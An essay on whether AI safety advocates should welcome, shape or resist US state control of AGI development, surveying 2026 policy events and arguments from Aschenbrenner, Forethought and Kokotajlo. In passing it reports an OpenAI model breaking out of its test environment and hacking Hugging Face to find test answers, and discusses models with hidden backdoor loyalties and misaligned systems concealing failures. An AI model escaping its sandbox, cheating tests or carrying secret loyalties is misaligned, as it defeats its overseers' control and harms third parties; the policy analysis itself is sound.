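# Should AI Safety Advocates Welcome, Shape or Resist Government Control of AGI Development?

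## What is government consolidation of AI?

Government consolidation of AI is any process that brings the development of the most advanced AI systems under the control of one state, whether or not the state owns the companies that build them. Private companies, mainly in the United States and China, now do most of this work. American officials have begun to take a much closer interest in it. Safety advocates (the researchers, organisations and campaigners whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI) disagree about how to respond. Some want the state to take over, some think it may do so anyway and try to make the result less dangerous, and others oppose the idea.

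### The technology and its makers

The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. In September 2026, however, President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), so an American official who uses the term may mean ordinary software.

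A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. "Frontier" is a relative term, so any law or takeover plan for frontier models covers a different set of systems each year.

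Training an AI model takes enormous computing power and produces a very large collection of numbers, the model weights. Copying the weights takes little more than access and storage space. Anyone who copies them has the model, which is why so much of the discussion of state control concerns spies.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard it is. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If alignment is easy, the main worry about a state project is who would hold the power it produced, whereas if alignment is hard, the worry is whether the people in charge would stop when they needed to.

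### Why a state might want control

Military value is the most obvious reason for a government to want control of AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports by early June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government that depends on a private model this way will want to be sure the supplier cannot withdraw it or forbid certain uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that year was about this kind of veto.

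Theft of model weights is another concern. Hastings-Woodhouse cites researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without government help. That is a good reason for some state involvement but a much weaker reason for state ownership, since a government can help protect weights it doesn't own.

Another risk is catastrophic accidents and misuse. An AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, or its developers might lose control of it. Companies do not always heed their own staff's warnings about such dangers. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that harm can also occur during training, or while a lab is using a model internally,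 before any product exists. Inspecting only finished products would come too late to prevent such harm, so people who worry about these cases tend to want control over development as well as sales.

According to the Cairo Review, a Chinese breakthrough might also push the US government towards a takeover, as might a major training run that officials learn about too late.

### The range of state control

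Nationalization, in the strict sense, means the state taking ownership or direct command of a company. It covers only the most extreme forms of government consolidation.

At the light end, the government only monitors AI development. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI drew on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private firms to prioritise national defence needs. The order required companies to notify the government before training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it didn't require them to run any particular test. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

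Contracts give the government more control, because a customer as large as the Pentagon can shape what it buys. The Cairo Review describes a stage of "operational integration" in which labs run classified development streams, come to rely on defence and intelligence money, and allot computing capacity as the government directs. Some of this has started, with Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA.

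The best American example of coercion comes from the summer of 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an order inviting labs to show the government their most capable new models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) stresses that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Lawyers at the firm Paul, Weiss observe that the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify will be classified, so the public may never see them. On June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, its public version, and the public lost access to both. Officials had told Anthropic that they believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but gave no specifics.

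The restriction was temporary, but its effect on other companies may have lasted longer. On June 26 OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It released the model generally in July, after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress, a think tank fiercely critical of Trump, grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description seems right, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product will not treat a request from the same government as optional.

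Government ownership can be partial. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the president showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill on AI mentions "potential nationalization" as a possible response to superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets only as a sign of contingency planning. Ownership and control are only loosely related, and a minority stake might well give the state less say over a lab than the Commerce Department had over Anthropic in June, when the government held no stake in the company.

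The most extreme form of consolidation is a state AGI project, a single government-directed programme to build AGI. People often call it an "AGI Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how a president might bring this about without nationalizing any companies. Read literally, the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control where scarce materials, services and facilities go. If the government's own project took most of the advanced chips and data centres, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the other labs would still belong to their shareholders. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

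### One project or several

The amount of state control and the number of projects are separate variables, but people discussing an AGI Manhattan Project tend to conflate them.

China shows that a state can have strong control over AI while many separate projects continue. Beijing can steer its AI companies through model registration, state procurement, the allocation of computing power and administrative guidance, so it has little need to seize them, The Cairo Review argues. Chinese labs still compete hard with one another across Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. The Cairo Review predicts that American labs will drift towards something like the existing defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, classified work and priority for the government in a crisis. That would also leave several separate projects.

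AGI development could also become centralized without more government control. If the leading labs merged, or if one got so far ahead that investors stopped funding the others, development would be as centralized as in a Manhattan Project, but the government might have no more say in it than it has now.

The distinction between the number of AGI projects and the state's role in them matters because the usual arguments concern one or the other. If competing labs cut corners on safety and a single developer would feel less pressure to hurry, that is a reason to have one project, but it could be private. If only a state can keep out foreign spies, that is a reason for state involvement, which could mean guarding five separate companies. Neither argument alone is a reason to want a state AGI project in particular. The fear of power concentration, in which a small group gains control that others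 can no longer check, counts against a single project whoever runs it, though perhaps most of all when the same people also command an army.

### The Commission's recommendation

Government consolidation of AI became a pressing issue with a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated November 19, contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners singled out as the most important. The first of those ten is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members voted for the report, but they were voting on the whole document, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt about this item.

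Two specific actions follow the headline. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would provide the associated funding. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority grade for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of all others. Neither action would have the state buy a lab or merge the labs into one, and neither deals with safety. In the terms set out above, the commissioners asked for contracts and priority supply spread over many companies, but named the package after something far more centralized.

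The recommendation also defines AGI inconsistently. It first describes systems that are "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is higher, and the people running a programme to reach AGI would need to know which one to aim for.

The Commission can only advise, and two years later Congress had set up no such programme. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, 2026, makes 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identifies AI, chips and data security as the report's main themes.

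### The position in December 2026

The United States has no merged AGI project, and its leading labs remain private competitors. In June 2026 The Cairo Review judged the country "not close to formal nationalization" but said that soft nationalization, meaning government control built up through many separate policy levers without ownership, was already under way. Events since then fit that judgement. In July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Officials reportedly finished a framework for reviewing models before release in August, but it was still secret in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia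 signed a one-page White House accord that leaves them largely to police themselves, and Robles reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). By October 16 it had started work on a 120-day clock and told labs to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Informal pressure also extends beyond companies that are primarily AI labs. In November the board of the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated the chief executive it had fired eleven days earlier, after what it called "input from senior levels of the United States government" (quoted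 in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, 2026).

### Welcome, shape or resist

Safety advocates can take one of three broad stances toward a state AGI project. Those who welcome it call for the government to start one. Those who want to shape it don't call for one, but they prepare so that if one is created, it has better rules, better security and people who understand the dangers. Those who resist it work to prevent it.

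Hastings-Woodhouse's paper is a clear example of shaping government control. It takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable. It supposes that the US government has already put AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and proposes seven safety features for that project, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. One is an expert board with legal authority to refuse permission for new training runs. The paper argues that the scenario is worth thinking through if it is plausible at all, because a careless project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

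A stance on government control of AGI is a view about what to do, and is easily mistaken for a forecast. Predicting a state project doesn't mean endorsing it, since an advocate may think one is more likely than not within five years and spend those years fighting it. Others may want a state project but doubt that Congress will ever fund it.

People can also combine these stances. Someone who resists a state project may still draft safety rules for it in case it goes ahead. Someone else may welcome a project only on conditions, such as an independent board, and so differ from those who want to shape it mainly in being willing to call for it openly. People can also take different stances on different forms of government control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks,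 and in the same essay asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein, a law professor, quotes both passages and remarks that the export-control letter Anthropic had just received was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. Wanting a legal power to stop dangerous models is consistent with opposing how a particular administration uses the powers it has.

Some combinations are harder to sustain. Nobody can credibly lobby Congress to fund a project and to forbid it in the same session. Shaping and resisting also conflict, though less obviously. An opponent who writes a detailed plan for a project in case it goes ahead may give an official who wants the project the plan they lacked.

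## Why do some people want a state AGI project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a state project in June 2024, in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government's relationship with the labs would be closer to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture that included the big cloud companies, so the state might not own any of the project.

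He thinks that private labs cannot keep out foreign spies, and that the state should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also fears that competing labs will rush through the most dangerous stage of development, whereas a coordinated project could use some of its lead (how far ahead it is of the next developer or country) to make its systems safe.

### A prediction and a recommendation

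Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He argues that governments tend to ignore a fast-growing threat until it is imminent, and then act on an enormous scale. In early 2020 American officials played down covid, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. The government was slower to pursue the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for research, and a full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects governments to follow the same pattern with AI, acting once scientists and executives agree that AGI is close and a frightening demonstration convinces everyone else.

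He writes that "if the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." A government that starts a couple of years ahead has time to fix security, brief officials and turn rival labs into one working organisation. He thinks that if it steps in only at the very end, spies will already have the weights.

This argument compares an early project with a late one, and leaves out the possibility of no project. Suppose an advocate rates an early project at 40 out of 100, a late one at 20 and no project at 60, and that a project has probability *p* of happening without any lobbying. Waiting is then worth 20*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which is less than 40 only if *p* is above one half, so this advocate should ask for an early project only if they think one is more likely than not to happen anyway. Someone who rates no project below even a late one would want an early project whatever the value of *p*.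 Aschenbrenner seems to be in that position, since he calls The Project the only sane option. But advocates who dislike the idea and support it only because they expect it to happen anyway are relying entirely on his forecast.

### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the technology look good so far. He suggested that one of the first frightening demonstrations might be an AI system hacking critical systems on its own. In 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked Hugging Face, a separate company, looking for the answers to its test. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, discusses the incident in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Aschenbrenner also forecast that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve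 AI, would start in 2028 or 2029. That timetable is still plausible, since Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

The political forecasts are harder to score. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, with officials asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal came sooner, but Congress hasn't acted on it. The Super Intelligence Force so far looks more like a commission of inquiry than a weapons programme. In October 2026 its leaders agreed to commission a study of AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability", Stan reports, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting. According to Fortune, the task force will also consult consumers and religious organisations.

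Aschenbrenner also forecast that America would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. Nobody has publicly shown that such a leak happened, but a successful theft might well stay secret, so the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted.

The central forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true. The Cairo Review gives reasons to doubt that the labs will merge. They are deeply tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, and a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, antitrust and the constitution. *Soft Nationalization*, an article on how Washington might gain control of the labs, made a rival prediction that has fit events better so far. It predicts that the government will meet its security needs in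 nearly all scenarios by combining separate policy levers, and will take over fully only as a last resort.

Aschenbrenner could reply that his comparison with Boeing allowed for this. If "some form of" project includes private labs that do classified work and wait for official approval before releasing models, it was largely in place by December 2026. If it means one merged lab in a secure facility, there is little sign of it. The looser prediction is much more likely to come true, but it supports his case less, because several companies with defence contracts can still race each other.

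### Security against spies

Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is almost enough to justify a government project. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an earlier essay in the series, he says that labs can barely stop amateurs with ready-made hacking tools, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. Security matters even to someone who cares only about alignment, because if China steals the weights of a dangerous model, the American developer's precautions won't apply to the stolen copy. Aschenbrenner thinks adequate security would require help from the intelligence agencies, severe vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres.

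Others agree about the threat. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that Chinese theft of weights was "quite plausible", and that security staff at AI companies thought so too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, judges that foreign powers have probably already penetrated the labs. But it gives reason to doubt that government control would solve the problem. A national project that used today's components might install Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its data centres, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

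Companies could adopt any of the protective measures without merging. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggests that companies could share a data centre while each keeps its own chips, with the government providing power and guards. He does want a single project eventually, but he would improve security first. Merging the labs would leave fewer buildings and people to watch, but a spy inside the project could then reach everyone's secrets. Brundage would consider dividing the secrets between teams to limit the damage, but he worries that dividing them too much might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

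### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence. Democracies don't let private citizens command nuclear arsenals, and he thinks an AI lab's chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The executive wouldn't need the staff to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas he says the special governance arrangements of AI labs failed their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

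People with very different politics make the same argument. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says oligarchs can't be left in charge of it.

This is a good argument against letting a company have the final say. But a law could give the government the final say over five companies just as it could over one. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were crude and perhaps mistaken, but they showed that the government can overrule a lab without running an AGI project. Aschenbrenner's plan would also leave a good deal in private hands. He notes that companies make parts for nuclear weapons but aren't allowed to hold a finished one, and admits that his plan would give companies a larger role than they have had with any earlier weapon of mass destruction. If contractors can hold superintelligence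 safely under government orders, it isn't clear why they have to merge first.

The argument also relies on checks that a secret project could avoid. The leaders of the Manhattan Project kept it secret from Congress and even from the vice president. Aschenbrenner would rather not repeat this, and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. He also says we will need the government "regardless of the Administration". Anyone worried about power concentration will find that hard to accept.

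These arguments depend heavily on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One important difference is that AI companies already have a mass market, whereas the government built the bomb before civilian nuclear power existed. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses of superintelligence to come later too, but a state project would have to take something away from existing customers or run alongside a commercial industry that keeps improving its own models.

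### Time for safety work

Ending the race between American labs is the benefit that comes closest to requiring a single project. *Should we nationalize AI development?*, an early exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the simplest version of the argument. Whoever builds AGI first gets all the rewards, so companies put capabilities ahead of alignment. If the government banned private AGI work and hired the researchers into one agency, that agency would have more talent and fewer rivals, and could devote more of its effort to alignment.

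Brundage adds that the world's best safety engineer can currently help only one lab, which may not be the one with the most advanced model. He also thinks a large lead would protect against reckless competitors, since a small project that far behind couldn't win even if it ignored safety completely.

Regulation could also slow every lab at once, but Aschenbrenner argues that it would react too slowly in an intelligence explosion, when the situation might change every week. He imagines officials with ambiguous alignment results who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights. This is his best argument for one project over several regulated companies, since a single director can stop everything without having to convince five firms that the other four have stopped.

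The safety benefit depends on how long the lead is. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with expert AI help, because a misaligned system might hide its failures until it was too late and researchers might have to stop and start over several times. He thinks it will probably take more than a year. If he is right, merging the American labs won't help much unless they are years ahead of China or China agrees to slow down too. Merging could lengthen the lead, since no company has most of the relevant computing power and each knows things the others don't. But for the same reasons, Brundage expects a merged project to advance faster, which would leave less time to notice problems unless someone decides to stop.

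The case for a state project also depends on officials who want to use its lead to slow down when necessary. Aschenbrenner says that the head of The Project will have to build AGI "and to build it fast", which is hard to reconcile with being expected to stop when test results look worrying. One participant in the Forum exchange objected that the government cared less about existential risk from AI than the leading companies did, and knew less about it. Its most prominent message on AI was that it wanted to stay ahead of China. The agency's proposer answered that officials were ignorant rather than indifferent, and that the agency would employ many of the labs' own worried researchers. That is probably true, but hiring them doesn't give them the authority to stop a training run.

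In the discussion under *Soft Nationalization*, a contributor likewise saw a wide gap between policymakers, who focus on current security concerns, and AI researchers who think about superintelligence. The gap has probably narrowed since, because officials who commission a study of "model control" have at least heard of the problem. But having heard of it doesn't mean they would be willing to give up part of a lead over China because of an ambiguous test.

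### Fewer developers

Another argument for government control is non-proliferation. Each additional group that can build AGI might lose control of it or use it to seize power. If *n* developers each have an independent chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 5%, the risk is about 23% with five developers, compared with 5% with one.

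These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula makes the argument look stronger than it is. Labs use similar methods, so they may all fail for the same reason, in which case merging them would reduce risk much less. A merged project might also have a higher *q* than any of the labs it replaced. In this example, merging would reduce risk only if the project's own risk stayed below 23%, which it might not if the project were secretive and racing a foreign rival.

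Non-proliferation needs a strong government, but a law that licensed only two or three companies to build the most capable systems would reduce the number of developers, as a state project would. The government would then have to deal with other countries. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies like the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, roughly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. Washington could make that offer whether it ran a single state project or licensed three companies.

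Not all safety advocates want fewer developers. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's team, would slow AI research, make it public and let other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, "or maybe one president", to control armies of brilliant AI systems. He shares the fear of losing control of AI, but would address that risk through a verified agreement between the US and China, with each country regulating its own companies.

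Safety advocates who accept the non-proliferation argument can act on it by telling officials how powerful AGI could be, which is one of the few ways they can affect how AGI arrives. Governments that understand this will probably want to control AGI and stop others from getting it. But explaining AGI's power is a separate task from explaining the danger of misalignment, and officials may act only on the first message. They might then start a more hostile race, put AGI in the hands of someone who abuses it, or act too late to stop the techniques from spreading. An advocate can reasonably accept the whole argument and still not know whether to tell officials how powerful AGI could be. By late 2026 doing so was also less useful than before, because a government with a Super Intelligence Force doesn't need safety advocates to tell it that AI matters, though it may still need them to explain alignment.

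### Who is asking for a project?

Few safety researchers seem to have called openly for a national AGI project in 2025 or 2026, and most of those who come close to that position want something different. Kokotajlo wants strong government action and several developers. Brundage wants a single international, civilian project, because he thinks neither a profit-seeking company nor a government pursuing its national interest should build the most dangerous AI. His project would concentrate the technology in one place but involve many people in decisions about it, with public input on acceptable risk and perhaps some decisions by randomly chosen citizens. He isn't sure the plan is right, and says the lack of detailed proposals is the biggest obstacle to support for it.

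*The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, a forum post, urges the AI safety movement to ally with the organised left. In the discussion around it, one participant offers more tentative support for some form of nationalization, because misalignment could result from a political failure to coordinate the arms race. The participant also recognises that the cause might be a purely technical failure, which nationalization wouldn't fix.

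The louder calls in 2026 came from people whose main subject isn't AI safety. One, besides Ackerman's, was *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and Sanders (2026). They point out that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies, and say that market incentives then co-opted them. Their proposal applies only if investors abandon the labs, so it is partly a plan for what to do if the labs go bankrupt.

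In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wants a large public research effort to build trustworthy AI. CFG's *CERN for AI* says that the EU can't rely on foreign, profit-driven companies, or on regulation alone, to make frontier AI safe. Aschenbrenner says much the same about American startups and American regulation. But if governments elsewhere also decide that they can't trust foreign companies, there may be more frontier projects, which is the opposite of what people who make the non-proliferation argument want.

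## Why do others oppose a state AGI project?

Safety advocates who oppose a state AGI project disagree about what should happen instead. Some fear giving so much power to one organisation and would rather have several well-regulated companies. Others think nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely and would object to a private project just as strongly.

The most careful treatment of the worry about power is Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), which they describe as a rough research note. It examines what would change if the West had a single AGI project, working closely with the US government, instead of several.

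### How one project would concentrate power

Most directly, the project would have no Western competitors. It would have more resources than any one lab would have otherwise, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to spot wrongdoing or a reason to expose it. Engineers at OpenAI currently have both when they look at Anthropic's models, but in a merged project they would be colleagues of Anthropic's engineers.

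The public would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good products quickly and cheaply or lose customers, whereas a monopoly can keep its best systems for itself. Forethought has in mind systems that could transform what their users can do, so everyone outside the project would become weaker relative to the people inside it.

A single project would probably also be closer to the government. AGI developers will work with the US government however many of them there are, but a president can get much more involved in one project than in five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each be less able to restrain the other.

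Good design could prevent some of this. A state project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, publish its risk analyses, and accept a ban on political lobbying. Forethought objects that companies share their products because they would fail otherwise, while a monopoly would share only because a rule required it. A powerful enough project might ignore the rule or get it changed.

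The events of 2026 suggest that having several companies doesn't guarantee access either. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, customers could still turn to OpenAI, but OpenAI then held back its own next model at the government's request. This supports Forethought's worry about closeness to the government, but it also means that opponents of a state project can't rely on having several companies to keep AI widely available unless the government lets those companies compete.

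### The risk of a coup

People who want to seize power illegally have usually needed many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, so a small group that controlled it might need almost nobody else.

Forethought argues that a single project would make it easier to seize power. With rival labs, plotters would face opponents with similar AI systems, and commercial pressure would push every lab to sell its best models. A single project could keep a large advantage for much longer.

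A state project could also build models with secret loyalties, which are biases, hidden from everyone else, towards the interests of the developers or a small group of them. Such a model might give advice that subtly favours them, or obey a hidden instruction that only they can trigger. If banks, ministries and the army all used it, these institutions might seem to work normally until the people it served needed them. Finding a secret loyalty takes technical experts who are independent of the project, and there would be fewer of them if every lab had merged.

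In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo explains why plotters would want the president on their side. If they didn't tell the White House, a whistleblower could alert the president, who might shut the project down. If they had already briefed the president on a powerful technology that China mustn't get, the president would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to hold on to power. For example, they might worry about standing trial for reckless decisions and ask their AI systems how to avoid it.

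The best reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that a private chief executive could also stage a coup, and that the checks on government are much older and better tested than those on AI labs. In Situational Awareness, he points out that the American military could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving companies their own nuclear arsenals. He also says labs' internal controls are so poor that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. It might therefore be easier to build a secret loyalty into an AI at a careless company than in a well-guarded state project.

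But his own forecast weakens this reply. He relies partly on generals refusing illegal orders, yet he expects billions of superintelligent agents to run the economy and the military before long. AI systems would refuse such orders only if they had been trained to, and the project would train them. *America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. It calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person can use the technology unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for this, since an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

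Private labs already concentrate power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that a handful of companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them, which neither a merged state project nor the current arrangement would provide.

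Still, a chief executive who plots a coup has to defeat a government that wants to stop it, whereas if the head of a state project plots with the president, the government is part of the plot. This seems to me the best reason for keeping AGI developers separate from the state. But separation only helps if officials watch the companies closely enough to notice a plot, so anyone who opposes a state project for this reason should want a good deal of government oversight.

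### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A state project would almost certainly classify much of its work. Kokotajlo's case against secrecy applies to companies as well as governments. In April 2025 he guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about it, and he expected developers to keep AGI secret for longer. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the latest systems were aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously, and the White House would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks.

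Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued about it and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

He wants developers to publish what their best internal systems can do, along with a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, though not to the weights. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to examining safety cases and looking for misalignment.

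The obvious objection to this openness is that rivals would learn from it. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse, but he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. He expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't, much as the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is plausible for the main facts but less convincing for the details, since a few of those 10,000 researchers would probably pass on things that Chinese spies hadn't already found.

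Companies keep secrets too, so secrecy is a reason to oppose a state project only if it would be more secretive than they are. It probably would be, because its own leaders would have a large say in what was classified and could threaten staff with prison for leaking it, whereas Congress can pass a law that makes companies publish safety cases.

### Competition on safety

Competition can make labs cut corners, but Forethought thinks it can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. That last condition seriously weakens this argument, because a misaligned model might behave well in everyday use.

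Having several projects also means more attempts at alignment. Suppose each has a 40% chance of working out how to align AGI. The chance that nobody succeeds is 60% with one project, but only about 8% with five independent projects. The non-proliferation argument applies the same reasoning to catastrophe, since each extra project is another chance for one to happen.

Which matters more depends on how powerful the systems are. While failures are still survivable, one lab can change what the others do by finding a good method, or clear evidence that the usual methods are dangerous. But it would have to share valuable research with its competitors, and it might refuse. Once a single misaligned system could do irreversible harm, a breakthrough at another company may not help. So the case for several projects is stronger for the next few years of research than for the final step to superintelligence.

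### One target or several

Opponents have a weaker case on information security. Forethought accepts that, other things being equal, a single project would be harder to steal from than several, because there would be fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. The project would also have more money and better access to the government's security experts.

However, a single national project might be harder to protect from spies than separate labs. It would be a more tempting target, so China might try harder to steal from it and start sooner, before the defences were ready. It might also employ more people. If the government merged three labs of 100 people each and then hired 700 more to beat China, spies would have 1,000 people to approach instead of 300.

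Forethought isn't sure whether a single project's added security would outweigh the added motivation to steal its model weights. It thinks such a project is more likely to keep the weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

Supporters of a merger can reply that spies need to breach only one of several labs. Suppose they have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three labs and independent thefts, each lab would have to keep its own risk down to about 21% to hold the chance of at least one theft to 50%. If the same agency protected all three, their defences would tend to hold or fail together, so each lab could have a somewhat higher risk without raising that overall chance.

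Much of the opponents' case depends on whether the US government could protect several labs properly. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why it couldn't, but say they aren't experts on this. I think one project would probably be somewhat more secure, but opponents can accept that as long as several projects would be secure enough.

### A slow project might be safer

Governments can also be incompetent. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a state project would handle the hardest decisions well, and says its competence may be the most important open question. The Manhattan Project is only a partly reassuring precedent. Situational Awareness recounts that the British government concluded in March 1941 that an atomic bomb was inevitable, but the American committee responsible ignored the British report for months.

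Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, though, might see a slow project as an improvement. If several departments have to approve each training run, researchers get more time to study the previous model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) opposes a national race to AGI, but it lists bureaucracy among the things that might make a national project less focused on racing, along with civilian advisers, public input, cautious leaders and beliefs about the risks.

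Those are better ways to slow down than a state project, and I wouldn't support one in the hope that bureaucracy would delay AGI. Bureaucracy delays safety research too, and an organisation that takes months to approve a training run may also take months to act on a warning. A merged project also might not be slow, as Brundage warns.

### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's best guess is that centralizing AGI development would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. It also expects centralization to intensify the race with China. It expects less racing between Western companies, but doubts that centralization would do much to prevent an AI takeover, partly because regulation could reduce that racing too.

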